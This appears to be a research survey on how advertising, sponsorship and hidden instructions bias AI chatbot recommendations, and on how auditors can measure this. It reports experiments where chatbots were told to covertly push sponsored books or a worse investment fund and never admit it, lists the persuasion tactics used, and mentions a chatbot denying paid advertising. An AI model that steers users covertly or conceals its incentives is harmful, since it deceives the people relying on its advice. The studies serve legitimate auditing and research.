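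*AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) describes a test of twelve models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 33 clinical cases written by doctors. The models received each case either alone or directly after a real, clearly labeled drug advertisement. The patient and the treatment options stayed the same. The models chose the advertised drug in 35% of answers without the advertisement and in 47.6% with it.

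In the main experiment, the models chose among four drugs, so an auditor without the control condition might have assumed a baseline of 25%. The auditor would then have estimated the advertisement's effect at almost 23 points instead of 12.6. The models already preferred some of the advertised drugs, perhaps for good reasons.

The average also hides large differences between companies. *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude : une publicité suffit à orienter leurs recommandations de médicaments* (Jeannot, 2026), a Swiss doctor's summary of the paper, reports effects of over 20 points for all three Gemini models and between 3 and 18 points for OpenAI's models. The three most advanced Claude models showed no clear effect. In four combinations of model and case, the advertisement raised the drug's share from 0% to 100%. Two of these involved dapagliflozin, a heart failure treatment.

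The advertisements shifted the models' choices among acceptable treatments, so a doctor who checked the answers against clinical guidelines would have seen nothing wrong. They did not clearly increase recommendations of unsuitable drugs or unproven supplements. Readers also could not rely on the answers to reveal the influence, since only 29.9% mentioned the advertisement in a sample where the models explained their choices freely. Answers that recommended the advertised drug repeated 52.7% of the advertisement's arguments, compared with 19.4% in the other answers.

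Omar and colleagues placed the advertisement in the text that the model read, and each conversation contained only one question. The result therefore applies to a chatbot that receives advertising along with the user's question. If a company keeps advertisements out of the model's input, they can't influence its answers in this way. The researchers didn't test whether the answers changed any prescriptions.

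### Telling a model that it is a competitor's

A company's chatbot might also favour the company's own products. This is hard to test, because Google's assistant may be right to recommend Google's software. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, avoided this problem by telling the same system that it was one company's model or another's.

The researchers gave each model a list of very positive and very negative words and asked it to write one of two names, such as GPT or Gemini, after each word. A score of 50% means no preference, and 100% means the model put its own name after every positive word and the competitor's after every negative one. They tested GPT-4o both on ChatGPT's public website and through the API, the direct connection software developers use.

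| How GPT-4o received the task | Preference for GPT over Gemini |
|---|---|
| Public website | 98.4% |
| API, with no statement of identity | 52.7% |
| API, with a line saying it was ChatGPT | 94.3% |
| API, with a line saying it was Gemini | 0.2% |

The last two rows use a mirrored design. Half of the difference between them is 47 points, almost the largest effect the scale allows. Both rows used the same model and the same two names, so neither GPT's real merits nor anything the model had learned about Gemini can explain the difference. Gemini 2.0 Flash's preference shifted in the same direction but did not always reverse completely.

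To check whether the model was only playing a part, Lehr and colleagues added an instruction to be neutral and unbiased, and Gemini's preference stayed the same. They also found that models favoured their stated identity when evaluating job candidates and AI technologies, which is closer to real advice than sorting words. The study dates from 2025, and a preference in word associations may not carry over to product recommendations in newer models.

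The second row of the table shows that auditors can miss a model's preference if they test it only through the API. GPT-4o showed no preference for its maker through the API but a very strong one on the website. A single line in the system prompt was enough to produce the difference.

### How many times to ask

Chatbots give different answers to the same question, and an auditor has to separate this variation from tilt. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) measured the variation with 117 product questions that people had typed into chatbots. They sent each question three times to each of five services: ChatGPT's website, Gemini's website, both companies' APIs and Google Search, which sometimes shows an AI-written summary called an AI Overview. Of the 1,755 requests, 1,536 produced an answer.

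The overlap between two answers is the number of products that appear in both divided by the number that appear in either. If one answer recommends phones A, B and C and the next recommends C, D and E, the overlap is one in five, or 0.2. Repeated answers from ChatGPT's website had an average overlap of 0.18, compared with 0.29 for Gemini and 0.42 for AI Overviews. The true figures are somewhat higher, because the comparison treated "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products.

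ChatGPT also used phrases of personal preference, such as "my pick", most often. They appeared in 79% of its answers that recommended a product, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for AI Overviews. A shopper who reads such a firm recommendation is unlikely to guess that asking again might produce a different one.

With so much variation, a few requests can give a misleading picture. Suppose a chatbot recommends a certain phone in 20% of its answers to a question. An auditor who asks the question three times has about a 51% chance of never seeing the phone, since 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the auditor needs to ask 14 times.

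Measuring tilt takes more, because the auditor has to compare two versions of each question, for example with and without a sponsor. Write *Q* for the number of different questions, *m* for the number of times the auditor sends each version, and *p* for the share of answers that recommend the product. The sponsor's effect will also differ from question to question, typically by some amount *t*. The margin of error, half the width of the 95% confidence interval, is then roughly

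margin ≈ 1.96 × √[(*t*² + 2*p*(1 − *p*) / *m*) / *Q*]

Repeating a question reduces only the second term inside the brackets, while adding new questions reduces both. The table assumes that *p* is 20% and *t* is 20 points.

| Different questions | Times each version is sent | Total requests | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 117 | 1 | 234 | ±10.9 points |
| 117 | 3 | 702 | ±6.9 points |
| 351 | 1 | 702 | ±6.3 points |
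| 117 | 10 | 2,340 | ±4.9 points |
| 1,170 | 1 | 2,340 | ±3.4 points |
| 117 | 30 | 7,020 | ±4.1 points |

With a fixed number of requests, asking new questions gives a better estimate of a chatbot's average tilt than repeating the same ones. Repeats are still necessary to find out how a chatbot treats a particular question, or how much its answers to the same question vary.

This also affects how much we can rely on the earlier experiments. Omar and colleagues analysed 258,559 answers, but these covered only 33 cases. If the advertisement's effect typically varied by 20 points from case to case, the margin of error for clinical cases in general would be about 7 points, however many answers they collected. Wu and colleagues ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of customer, which gives a margin of about 10 points. That margin covers only chance variation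 within their flight-booking test, so an auditor can't apply it to hotels or insurance.

### Turning a promise into a test

Companies already sell ads in chatbots. According to *Just Ask for a Table*, Google extended ads to AI Overviews on desktop computers in May 2025, and OpenAI began testing them in ChatGPT in January 2026. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that OpenAI expanded its ads to 31 European markets in August 2026.

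OpenAI promises to keep advertisements separate from ChatGPT's answers. The marketing company Goodie reports that sponsored placements appear below the answer, and that David Dugan, who heads OpenAI's advertising products, sums up the company's principles as "answer independence, privacy, and user control". Anyone can see where the advertisements appear, but answer independence, which means that advertising does not influence what ChatGPT recommends, is harder to check because ChatGPT may recommend an advertiser's product on its merits.

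A testable version would be that buying advertisements in ChatGPT changes the share of relevant answers that recommend the advertiser's product by less than 2 percentage points. The claim needs a threshold because no experiment can prove that an effect is exactly zero. The 2-point threshold is a matter of judgment, and OpenAI and the auditor should agree on a figure before the test.

The auditor could recruit companies that are willing to switch their advertising on and off in randomly chosen weeks, send the AI the same product questions throughout, and compare its recommendations of each company's products in the weeks with and without advertising. The company's reputation would be the same in both sets of weeks, so it couldn't explain a difference. Comparing advertisers with other companies would not be a fair test, because companies that can afford to advertise probably also have better-known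 products.

If ChatGPT recommends a typical product in 20% of answers, comparing about 12,000 answers with advertising and 12,000 without would measure the difference with a margin of error of 1 percentage point. An estimated difference of 0.5 points would then have an interval from −0.5 to 1.5, and the promise would pass the test. An estimate of 4 points would have an interval from 3 to 5, and the promise would fail. An estimate of 2 points would have an interval from 1 to 3, and the result would be inconclusive. The real test would need more answers, because answers about the same company in the same week tend to be similar.

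OpenAI could run a simpler experiment by withholding all advertisements from randomly chosen conversations. But this would miss any preference for advertisers that ChatGPT showed whether or not an advertisement appeared. Either test should include follow-up questions, because the influence that Omar and colleagues found could return if an advertisement's text remains in the model's input for its next answer.

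The promise also covers only the answer, so an advertisement below it may still affect what people buy. Deployers other than OpenAI can build shopping assistants that promote products openly or covertly. Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026) did so in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* to study what shoppers choose.

### Test accounts and real users

An output audit measures the answers that its test accounts receive, and real users may get different ones. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues used a fresh browser without a login for every chatbot question, so that earlier conversations could not affect the answers. This makes the comparison clean, but many real users are logged in and have a long history with the chatbot. These differences may matter, since Wu and colleagues found that a few hints about a customer's occupation changed the average rate of sponsored recommendations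 by 15 points.

Testing through an API takes the auditor further from what users see. When Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent the same question to ChatGPT's website and its API within a fraction of a second, the two answers shared on average 12% of the websites they cited, compared with 15% for Gemini. The researchers could not be sure that both routes used the same model, so they do not attribute the whole difference to the route.

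A company could also recognise the auditor's traffic and give it neutral answers. Nobody has shown that a chatbot company does this, but an outsider who uses only artificial accounts could not rule it out. To address this, auditors could recruit volunteers to send the test questions from their own accounts, in randomly assigned versions, or get access to the company's records. In August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", which obliges OpenAI to undergo independent audits and give researchers access to data.

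### When a popular brand deserves its rank

Many audits find that chatbots favour well-known brands. *The Popular Get More Popular* (Monaco, Lenti and Pierri, 2026) collected 19,200 answers to shopping questions for the Italian market. The most popular fifth of brands received between 1.4 and 2.8 times as many citations as the average brand. This could be a bias towards popular brands, but those brands may also be popular because they are good.

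Monaco and colleagues therefore also tested one change at a time. They gave four models five product pages to rank. When they replaced the brand name on one page with an invented name and left the product description unchanged, the page fell in the ranking. Rewriting the text to appeal to AI systems, while keeping the same facts and the real name, made almost no difference.

So the name itself affects the ranking, but this may be justified. As Monaco and colleagues acknowledge, established brands often have better quality control and more satisfied customers, and a product page won't always show this. A shopper choosing between two products with identical descriptions might sensibly pick the established brand. To find out whether the models give the name too much weight, an auditor would need an independent measure of quality, such as laboratory tests or return rates.

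The same difficulty affects *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked Gemini, GPT and DeepSeek more than 2,000 questions on ten topics, including running shoes, hotel chains and travel destinations. Gemini and GPT, which American companies develop, markedly favoured American brands and places. The pattern held for several types of customer, including budget-conscious and health-conscious ones. But the researchers had no measure of which running shoes, for example, are best, so they could not determine how much of the preference was undeserved.

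Medicines come closer to a fair test, because different companies sell products with the same active ingredient. JST's *AIモデルによる薬剤推奨は特定製品に集中* (2026), a press release from Japan's science and technology agency, describes an analysis of about 880,000 drug recommendations from five models. For a given disease and active ingredient, the same product ranked first in 97.5% of cases on average, although several were available. The models tended to prefer the original brand to cheaper generic versions. Wanjek (2026), in *When AI Recommends a Drug, Marketing May Be Calling the Shots*, adds that the choices often differed from what doctors prescribe and that following them substantially raised costs in a simulation. Because the products share an active ingredient, medical merit can explain little of this preference. The preference did not depend on payment from drug companies, so banning sponsored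 answers would not remove it.

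## A shopping chatbot told to sell sponsored books

An output audit can show whether a chatbot favors sponsored products, but not whether shoppers follow its recommendations. To test this, Salvi and colleagues built an online bookshop and recorded what 2,012 people chose there. They ran two experiments, in January and February 2026, and preregistered their hypotheses and planned analyses for both. The participants were Americans who read e-books at least one or two days a week. Each picked one e-book as a gift from a catalogue of 5,495 popular titles with an average price of $7.40.

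### Sponsorship by lottery

A publisher may pay to promote its best books, so Salvi and colleagues chose the sponsored books at random, as Wu and colleagues did with airlines. When a reader made a request to the chatbot, the software found the five books that best matched it and randomly chose one of them to be sponsored. The search version showed ten books per page, two of them sponsored. A book kept its status for a whole session, but it could be sponsored for one reader and not for another.

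A fifth of the books in every group were sponsored. A lottery picked them, so on average they were no better, no cheaper and no closer to what the reader had asked for than the other books. If promotion had no effect, about 20% of readers would choose a sponsored book. Any excess over that is due to promotion, either through the book's position or through what the chatbot writes about it. The lottery serves the same purpose as a mirrored design, because a good novel is as likely as a bad one to be sponsored.

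| Group | What the software did | Chose a sponsored book (95% interval) | Chance of choosing a book if sponsored, relative to not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | Listed sponsored books first on each page | 22.4% (18.3–26.5) | 1.2 times |
| Chat placement | Showed the sponsored book first, without promoting it | 26.8% (22.5–31.2) | 1.5 times |
| Active persuasion | Also promoted it, and hid that it was sponsored | 61.2% (56.4–65.9) | 6.3 times |
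| Persuasion with a label | Promoted it after a warning, with a "Sponsored" label | 55.5% (50.6–60.4) | 5.0 times |
| Concealed persuasion | Promoted it while trying not to arouse suspicion | 40.7% (35.9–45.5) | 2.7 times |

The last column is calculated from the choice rates. One in five books was sponsored, and under active persuasion 61.2% of readers chose a sponsored book. The other 38.8% chose from four times as many books, which averages 9.7% for each fifth of the books. Dividing 61.2 by 9.7 gives 6.3.

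### Why chat placement is the right comparison

Salvi and colleagues emphasise that the rate was nearly three times as high with persuasion as with search (61.2% versus 22.4%). But the search group used a search box, while the persuasion group talked to a chatbot told to sell, so both the interface and the instructions differed. The chat placement group helps separate these two effects. Its readers used the same five models and catalogue as the persuasion group and also saw the sponsored book first, but their chatbot wasn't told to promote it.

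The 38.8-point gap between search and persuasion therefore has two parts. Moving from search to chat added 4.4 points, with an interval from −4 to 13, so it may have added nothing. The instruction to sell added 34.4 points, with an interval from 25 to 43. These intervals are wider than usual because they account for ten comparisons. Replacing a shop's search box with a chatbot may cause no drift toward sponsors unless the chatbot is told to sell.

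If the chatbot's sales talk put nobody off a sponsored book, it persuaded nearly half of the readers who would otherwise have picked a different book (34 out of every 73) to choose a sponsored one. The drift across a whole shop could still be small. If one customer in ten used such a chatbot, the sponsored share of all sales would rise by about 3.4 percentage points, which a manager could easily attribute to a good month for those titles.

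Listing a book first had surprisingly little effect, given how many flights travel agents booked from the first screen. People choosing a book for themselves probably have more reason to read further down the list than an agent with a customer waiting.

Each chatbot ran on one of five models: the Chinese models Qwen3 235B and DeepSeek v3.2, or the American models Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Under active persuasion, the share of readers choosing a sponsored book ranged from 47.6% with GPT-5.2 to 67.9% with Claude. No difference between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and the researchers conclude that this generation of models shares the ability to sell. The results support a shared ability, since even the lowest share is far above 20%. But with about 80 readers per model in each group, the experiment could have missed large differences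 between the models.

### How the chatbot sold the books

The researchers used three language models to check the chatbot's descriptions for eleven sales techniques, and counted a technique only when all three models detected it. They compared the descriptions of sponsored books with those of the other books in the same conversation. Under active persuasion, superlatives and emotional language were 96 percentage points more common for sponsored books. Links to the reader's tastes were 65 points more common, and plausible praise that the catalogue did not support was 43 points more common.

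The chatbot also described the other books less favorably. Caveats and warnings were 55 points more common for those books, and flat descriptions that gave no reason to read the book were 42 points more common. The chatbot wrote an average of 67 more words about each sponsored book than about each of the others. Demonstrably false praise was only 3 points more common for sponsored books, so a fact-checker would have found little to object to, as in the flight-booking test by Wu and colleagues.

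Conversations in which the chatbot hedged more about the alternatives were the most likely to end with a sponsored choice. This does not prove that hedging caused those choices, because the chatbot chose its techniques during the conversation, and a reader who already liked the sponsored book may have prompted it to dismiss the others. Praise was also so common that the researchers had hardly any conversations without it for comparison. Still, an auditor who read only the description of the sponsored product would miss much of the sales pitch.

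### The label and the cost of concealment

The obvious remedy is to warn people about the promotion. Readers in the label group were told that the chatbot would promote some products, and they saw a label beside those products throughout. The share choosing a sponsored book was 5.7 points lower than under active persuasion, with an interval from 15 points lower to 4 points higher. That range is compatible with a label that does nothing and with one that removes over 40% of the effect of persuasion, so it doesn't support the common summary that "labels don't work". The best single estimate is that the label removes about a sixth of the effect.

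The researchers planned for 400 people per group to detect a difference of 10 points, which agrees with the usual sample-size formula. Detecting a difference of 5.7 points would have taken about 1,200 per group. The researchers also did not randomly assign people to see a label. The unlabelled group took part in the January experiment and the labelled group in the February one, although a gap of two or three weeks probably matters little. The chatbot sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality, which may have undone some of the label's effect.

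The label left most of the drift in place, because the labelled group still chose sponsored books 28.6 points more often than the chat placement group. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) similarly found, in an investment experiment, that a chatbot was just as influential when it came from a bank with a disclosed interest.

Hiding the sales pitch reduced its effect more than disclosing it did. The chatbot was told to avoid suspicion and to write descriptions of similar length, which made it treat the alternatives more evenly. Flat descriptions were only 8 points more common for the alternatives than for the sponsored books, down from 42. The effect of persuasion over chat placement fell from 34.4 points to 13.8.

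### Why complaints are a poor alarm

After choosing, readers said whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations and, if so, toward which books. The detection score in the last column below is zero for readers who noticed no bias. For the others, it is the share of the books they named that were sponsored.

| Group | Reported a bias | Named books that were sponsored, among those reporting | Detection score |
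|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 11.7% | 24.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat placement | 10.7% | 37.6% | 3.6% |
| Active persuasion | 22.3% | 80.1% | 17.9% |
| Persuasion with a label | 39.9% | 87.3% | 35.1% |
| Concealed persuasion | 14.6% | 68.0% | 9.5% |

A shop that relies on complaints to detect a pushy chatbot could miss concealed persuasion. The share of readers who reported a bias was 10.7% with chat placement and 14.6% with concealed persuasion, a difference that could be chance, while the share choosing sponsored books rose by almost 14 points. These readers were asked directly, whereas a real customer has to suspect something and then take the trouble to write in. Some people also report a bias when nobody is persuading them, so a steady trickle of complaints wouldn't show whether the chatbot had a hidden sales instruction.

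Satisfaction surveys would have been no better. Readers rated their experience at 4.16 out of 5 under both chat placement and active persuasion.

The content of complaints is more useful than their number. Under concealed persuasion, 68% of the books readers named were sponsored, compared with the 20% expected if they had named books at random. A regulator could collect complaints from many customers and check whether sponsors' products appear in them more often than their share of the listings would predict.

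In the label group, about 60% reported no bias despite the warning. Some of them probably knew the chatbot was promoting certain books but didn't consider open promotion biased, so the score of 35.1% may understate how many people noticed the promotion.

Salvi and colleagues consider concealed persuasion the most worrying version, because people chose sponsored books twice as often as they did under search, yet fewer than one in ten could identify which books were promoted. But concealment reduced sales and detection in about the same proportion. Compared with chat placement, active persuasion added 2.4 points to sponsored choices for each point it added to the detection score, and concealed persuasion added 2.3. A seller who wanted the most sales for a given level of detection would have gained nothing by hiding the pitch.

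People also fail to notice advertising when they are not shopping. In *Ads that Talk Back* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), 179 people used a chatbot for everyday tasks such as planning meals or writing a cover letter. Some got ordinary answers, some got answers with advertisements worked into the text, and some got those advertisements with a small "Sponsored" link underneath. The software chose a product to fit the topic and mentioned it about eight times per conversation. In one teacher's cover letter, it wrote that the teacher used the design tool Canva in class.

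Between 67% and 88% of participants in the advertising groups noticed products or brands, but fewer realised these were advertisements. Several assumed the chatbot had mentioned a company because it was popular and trustworthy, and some mistook the advertising links for references. About half of those with the "Sponsored" link did not notice it, and only a handful clicked on it. Far more people questioned the chatbot, and one complained that it had at first denied being paid to advertise.

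Participants rated GPT-4o as more helpful and more credible with hidden advertisements than without any. An operator who watched only the ratings would have thought the advertisements improved the product. But each group had about 30 people, so the study could reliably detect only large differences, and the higher ratings are merely suggestive. The study also recorded opinions rather than purchases, so it measures how well people notice advertising and provides little evidence about drift.

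### Were the readers worse off?

Before they learned what the experiment was about, readers could keep their book or swap it for $1. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the same choice again.

| Group | Kept the book at first | Kept it after learning the truth | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 33.1% | 31.8% | −1.2 |
| Chat placement | 30.3% | 27.0% | −3.2 |
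| Active persuasion | 37.6% | 32.4% | −5.2 |
| Persuasion with a label | 38.8% | 33.8% | −5.0 |
| Concealed persuasion | 38.2% | 33.0% | −5.2 |

On one reading, the buyers weren't harmed because they were content. Readers who had heard the sales pitch kept their books at least as often as the others. They were also about as confident that the book suited them and as likely to expect to read it within a month. Most of those who had kept the book still wanted it after learning the truth. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbot had genuinely convinced them.

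However, a buyer's conviction about a book is a weak test of harm when the sales pitch produced it. A reader who has just heard that a thriller is perfect for her will value it more, whether or not it suits her. Most people in every group also preferred a dollar to a book that cost several times as much, so few of them can have cared much about which book they got.

The 5.2-point drop after the reveal is more informative, but it understates the change among people who had kept their book, because it is a share of all readers, including the majority who had already taken the dollar. Of the roughly 150 people who had kept their book under active persuasion, 26 gave it up, or about one in six, while 5 people switched the other way. But readers in the chat placement group also changed their minds, though their chatbot had not tried to persuade them. The drop under persuasion was only 2 points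 larger than in that group, with a rough interval from −1 to 5, so part of the regret may be a general dislike of sponsorship. Whether a change of mind after the reveal is a good sign of steering also depends on what counts as legitimate influence.

The better argument that the chatbot steered readers is that it promoted one of the five books at random, so its praise carried no information about what the reader would enjoy. For nearly half of those who would have chosen another book, a random draw replaced their own judgment. They probably lost little, because all five books were popular and fitted the request, but a random choice among five mortgages could be expensive. Writers whose books the chatbot talked down had more reason to complain than the readers did. It can be true both that the chatbot steered people and that most of them ended up with a book they were happy with.

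Harm is easier to see when the drift is in price. In *The price of advice*, Zac and Gal (2025) gave 265 people €15 each to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and let them keep the change. Participants used ordinary search, ChatGPT, Gemini or a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer them toward more expensive products within the budget. That version told one person looking for a black T-shirt that it might be worth paying slightly more for something "a little more premium".

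People who used any of the chatbots spent more than those who used search, even though they trusted their tool less and found the task harder. The increase was largest with the customised ChatGPT, at over €1 on average, or about 7% of the budget. According to Zac and Gal, the more expensive purchases did not have better Amazon ratings, and users did not notice the manipulation.

As in the bookshop, the comparison with search doesn't isolate the effect of the instruction, because the extra euro includes whatever ordinary ChatGPT would have added. Only the difference between the two versions of ChatGPT is due to the instruction. The finding on quality is less firm than the finding on price. With about 66 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect a difference in ratings only if it was about half a standard deviation or more. Amazon ratings are also a poor measure of whether a T-shirt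 will last, which was part of the chatbot's argument for spending more.

### From the experiment to a real shop

Salvi and colleagues explicitly instructed the chatbot to "strongly nudge" people toward sponsored books, so their results do not show how common such steering is in real shops. In the two versions without a label, the instructions also told the model that participants had agreed to be deceived. A model might refuse the same orders from a retailer that did not say this, although many models in the flight-booking test favoured a sponsor when the instructions only suggested it.

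The readers had little at stake, since they were not spending their own money and the session took about 11 minutes. Someone buying a laptop would probably compare more options and look at reviews elsewhere, which the experiment did not allow. Repeated use could strengthen the effect if customers come to trust a helpful assistant, or weaken it if they tire of its enthusiasm. A real sponsor could also have its products promoted only to people likely to want them. That might sell more books than promoting them at random, and some of the extra sales would result from good advice.

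A retailer could answer most of these questions with its own customers by leaving the sales instruction out of randomly chosen conversations. The difference in sponsored purchases between the two groups would measure the drift. Return rates, prices paid and repeat purchases would be better than an offer of one dollar for judging whether customers were worse off.

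## Investment and personal advice with a known worse option

Salvi and colleagues could count the readers whose choices their chatbot changed, but they could hardly tell whether the change hurt anyone, because nobody can say which of five suitable novels is best. Greubel and colleagues avoided this problem by offering people a dominated option, which is worse than an available alternative in every possible circumstance, so advice to take it is bad for anyone who wants more money.

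Their 2,300 investors were members of the public, recruited online in April and May 2026. Each received 100 units of experimental money in each of six periods, and the researchers later paid out the total in pounds. In every period, the investor first chose how much to put into a fictitious share index, and the rest went into a savings account that paid no interest. The investor then saw the exact fees of two providers whose funds both tracked the index, and chose between them.

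### Two fees and a threshold

Each provider takes a fixed fee from every purchase and a percentage of the fund's value at the end. Write *x* for the amount invested per period, β for the purchase fee and α for the final percentage. The investor ends up with

final value = (*x* − β) × (1 − α) × *G*

where *G* is what one unit invested in every period would have grown to by the end. *G* depends only on the market, so it is the same for both providers.

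Suppose provider A charges 1 per purchase and 2% at the end, and provider B charges 3 and 1%. A is better when

(*x* − 1) × 0.98 > (*x* − 3) × 0.99

Multiplying out gives 0.98*x* − 0.98 > 0.99*x* − 2.97, or 1.99 > 0.01*x*, so A is better below 199 and B is better above it. Someone who invests 100 per period gets 97.02 × *G* from A and 96.03 × *G* from B. Someone who invests 300 gets 293.02 × *G* from A and 294.03 × *G* from B. In general, A is better when

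*x* < [β_B(1 − α_B) − β_A(1 − α_A)] / (α_A − α_B)

Which of two investments is better for someone usually depends on their tolerance for risk, since one may do better in a boom and the other in a slump. Here, a boom or a slump multiplies both results by the same *G*, so people who invest the same amount should choose the same provider, whatever their risk tolerance. The researchers can therefore identify a wrong choice without knowing anything about the person who made it.

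In the experiment, A charged 2 per purchase and 9% at the end, while B charged 6 and 3%, which puts the threshold at 66.7. Investors could not change *x* after seeing the fees, so advice could not alter which provider was better for them. The researchers randomly swapped the providers' invented brand names so that a preference for one name could not favour either set of fees.

### Choices with and without advice

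One group chose alone. A second consulted a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, which the researchers presented as a neutral AI adviser. A third used the same chatbot but learned that it belonged to their bank and that the bank could gain from their choice. Of the other two groups, one consulted ordinary participants and the other consulted participants who said they worked as financial advisers. These human advisers earned £2.50 if the investor picked the provider they were supposed to promote.

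Each adviser promoted a randomly chosen provider, so whether the advice was good or bad for the investor was also random. The last two columns show the results of applying the mirrored-design formulas to the published shares.

| Adviser | Investors | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one | Effect of direction (points) | Effect of having advice (points) |
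|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 63.7% (no promotion) | 63.7% (no promotion) | – | – |
| Neutral chatbot | 600 | 87.2% | 34.4% | 26.4 | −2.9 |
| Bank's chatbot, interest disclosed | 600 | 90.0% | 35.2% | 27.4 | −1.1 |
| Lay human | 600 | 80.1% | 48.8% | 15.7 | +0.8 |
| Professional human | 200 | 82.2% | 38.4% | 21.9 | −3.4 |

The neutral chatbot raised good choices by 23.6 points when it promoted the better fund and cut them by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one. The effect of direction has a 95% interval of roughly 23 to 30 points. The interval for the effect of having advice is about −9 to 4 points, so that effect may be zero.

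The second estimate is also less secure because the researchers randomized what each adviser promoted but not which group a person joined. They ran the groups one after another on different days, so 38% of the investors without advice came from Africa, compared with 16% of those with lay advisers. Adjusting for such differences changed the neutral chatbot's two effects only slightly, to 21.6 and 30.2 points.

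The chatbot achieved this even though most investors sent it only one message and its instructions limited each answer to three short sentences. It was told to steer undecided investors subtly toward one provider and never admit to it, but it was not given a script of arguments. When the researchers asked the same model neutrally which provider was better, it answered correctly in 99% of 1,000 test cases, so its bad advice came from the instruction, not a lack of ability.

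### Was the chatbot better at misleading than at helping?

Good advice had fewer people to move than bad advice, because only 36.3% of investors chose the worse fund without advice. The chatbot's good advice raised the share choosing the better fund by 23.6 points, and its bad advice lowered it by 29.3 points. If nobody moved against the advice, the good advice persuaded 65% (23.6 / 36.3) of the people who would otherwise have chosen wrongly, and the bad advice persuaded 46% (29.3 / 63.7) of those who would otherwise have chosen correctly. For lay advisers the figures are 45% and 23%. By this measure good advice was more persuasive than bad advice, though people who would have chosen wrongly may have been less sure of themselves and easier to persuade.

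The small effect of having advice is also misleading. Greubel and colleagues reported separate results for people who invested up to 66 per period, for whom A was better, and people who invested more, for whom B was better. The table shows how many people in each group chose B.

| Amount invested | No advice | Neutral chatbot promoting A | Neutral chatbot promoting B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 66 (A is better) | 71.9% | 25.6% | 84.2% |
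| 67 or more (B is better) | 87.7% | 48.4% | 95.0% |

Most people who chose alone picked B whether or not it suited them. The researchers suspect a habit of looking for the lowest management fee, the experiment's name for the final percentage. Advice to choose A could therefore change many choices, and advice to choose B only a few. Averaged over both kinds of advice, the chatbot moved people away from B by 17 points in the first group and 16 in the second. This shift helped small investors and hurt large ones, so the two effects nearly cancel when the outcome is "chose the better fund". An evaluator measuring which way advice moves people should therefore count choices by product as well as by quality.

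The large investors had higher financial literacy on average, and 87.7% of them chose the better fund on their own. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, fewer than half chose correctly, so their financial literacy evidently gave them limited protection.

### A disclosed interest

Greubel and colleagues expected people to discount advice from a bank's chatbot after learning that the bank might profit, but found no sign that they did. The effect of direction was 1 point larger with the bank's chatbot than with the neutral one, with an interval of about −4 to 6. Disclosure might therefore have reduced the 26-point effect by up to 4 points, but probably not by more. This limit is tighter than the one from the bookshop experiment on the "Sponsored" label.

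The result applies to a vague disclosure. Investors learned that another participant, playing the bank, would receive a bonus that depended on their choice, but not how large the bonus was or which provider triggered it. A specific disclosure such as "we earn £2.50 if you choose provider B" might have worked better. The bank's name could also have added authority that offset any suspicion.

Investors who guessed that the chatbot was promoting the fund that benefited the bank participant may also have followed its advice out of kindness. Under the payment formula, choosing the worse fund cost an investor less than 9 pence on average, while the bank participant gained £2.50. Such a small loss also gave investors little reason to check the sums. People choosing a pension might check more carefully, though many would find real fees harder to compare than the two in this study.

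In the University of Bayreuth's *How AI Influences Financial Decisions* (2026), Herweg argues that providers should have to align their advice with customers' interests, not just be transparent about using AI. The paper proposes that if two products offer the same benefits and one never pays more than the other, a firm should not recommend the worse one unless it records a reason specific to the customer. European law already forbids firms to pay staff for recommending one investment when another would suit the client better, and the researchers want regulators to clarify that a similar limit applies to programming a chatbot to favour a product.

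An auditor could enforce the proposed rule from a firm's records, without running an experiment on customers. The auditor would catch an adviser who recommends a fund when an otherwise identical one is cheaper, but would miss the adviser at the bank with five equally suitable funds, because none of those funds dominates another.

### Human advisers

Lay advisers moved choices 15.7 points toward what they promoted, about 12 points less than the bank's chatbot did (interval for the difference roughly 7 to 17). Investors in both groups knew that someone might profit from their decision, so disclosure does not explain the difference. But the advisers differed from the chatbot in more than being human. The chatbot was ordered never to deviate from its provider, whereas the advisers had only an incentive and could choose to be honest. Some advisers may also have struggled to work out what to say,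 since a third of investors could not find the better fund.

Professional advisers were closer to the chatbots. The effect of direction was 26.9 points for the two chatbot groups combined and 21.9 for the professionals, a difference of 5 points. Because the professional group had only 200 investors, the interval for that difference runs from about −2 to 12, so the experiment doesn't establish that AI steers people better than a professional does. The researchers verified the advisers' profession only by checking that their online profiles listed it.

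To explain the chatbots' advantage over people, Greubel and colleagues compared the conversations. Investors sent about as many messages to people as to chatbots. The chatbots mentioned fees more often, in 91% of conversations compared with 81% for people, but differences in the kinds of argument accounted for almost none of the gap. GPT-5 mini then rated how persuasive each conversation was from 1 to 9, without being told which advisers were chatbots. The chatbots averaged 6.2 and the people 4.7, and accounting for these ratings shrank the gap from 12.2 points to 2.2. The ratings are weak evidence because GPT-5 mini also wrote the chatbots' advice, although a model from another company gave similar results. The ratings also do little to explain why the chatbots' advice was more persuasive.

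An AI adviser can serve millions of customers at little extra cost, so a directional bias in its advice would matter even if the adviser influenced each customer no more than a human professional does.

### Hidden goals in everyday advice

Few personal decisions include an option that can be mathematically proven worse than another, so Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) wrote their own scenarios for *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*. They gave 233 people three scenarios each, either about purchases (a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medication, an online clothes shop) or about emotional problems (low self-esteem, a conflict with a close friend, criticism at work). Each scenario described a person's needs and offered four options, of which the researchers considered one best and three harmful.

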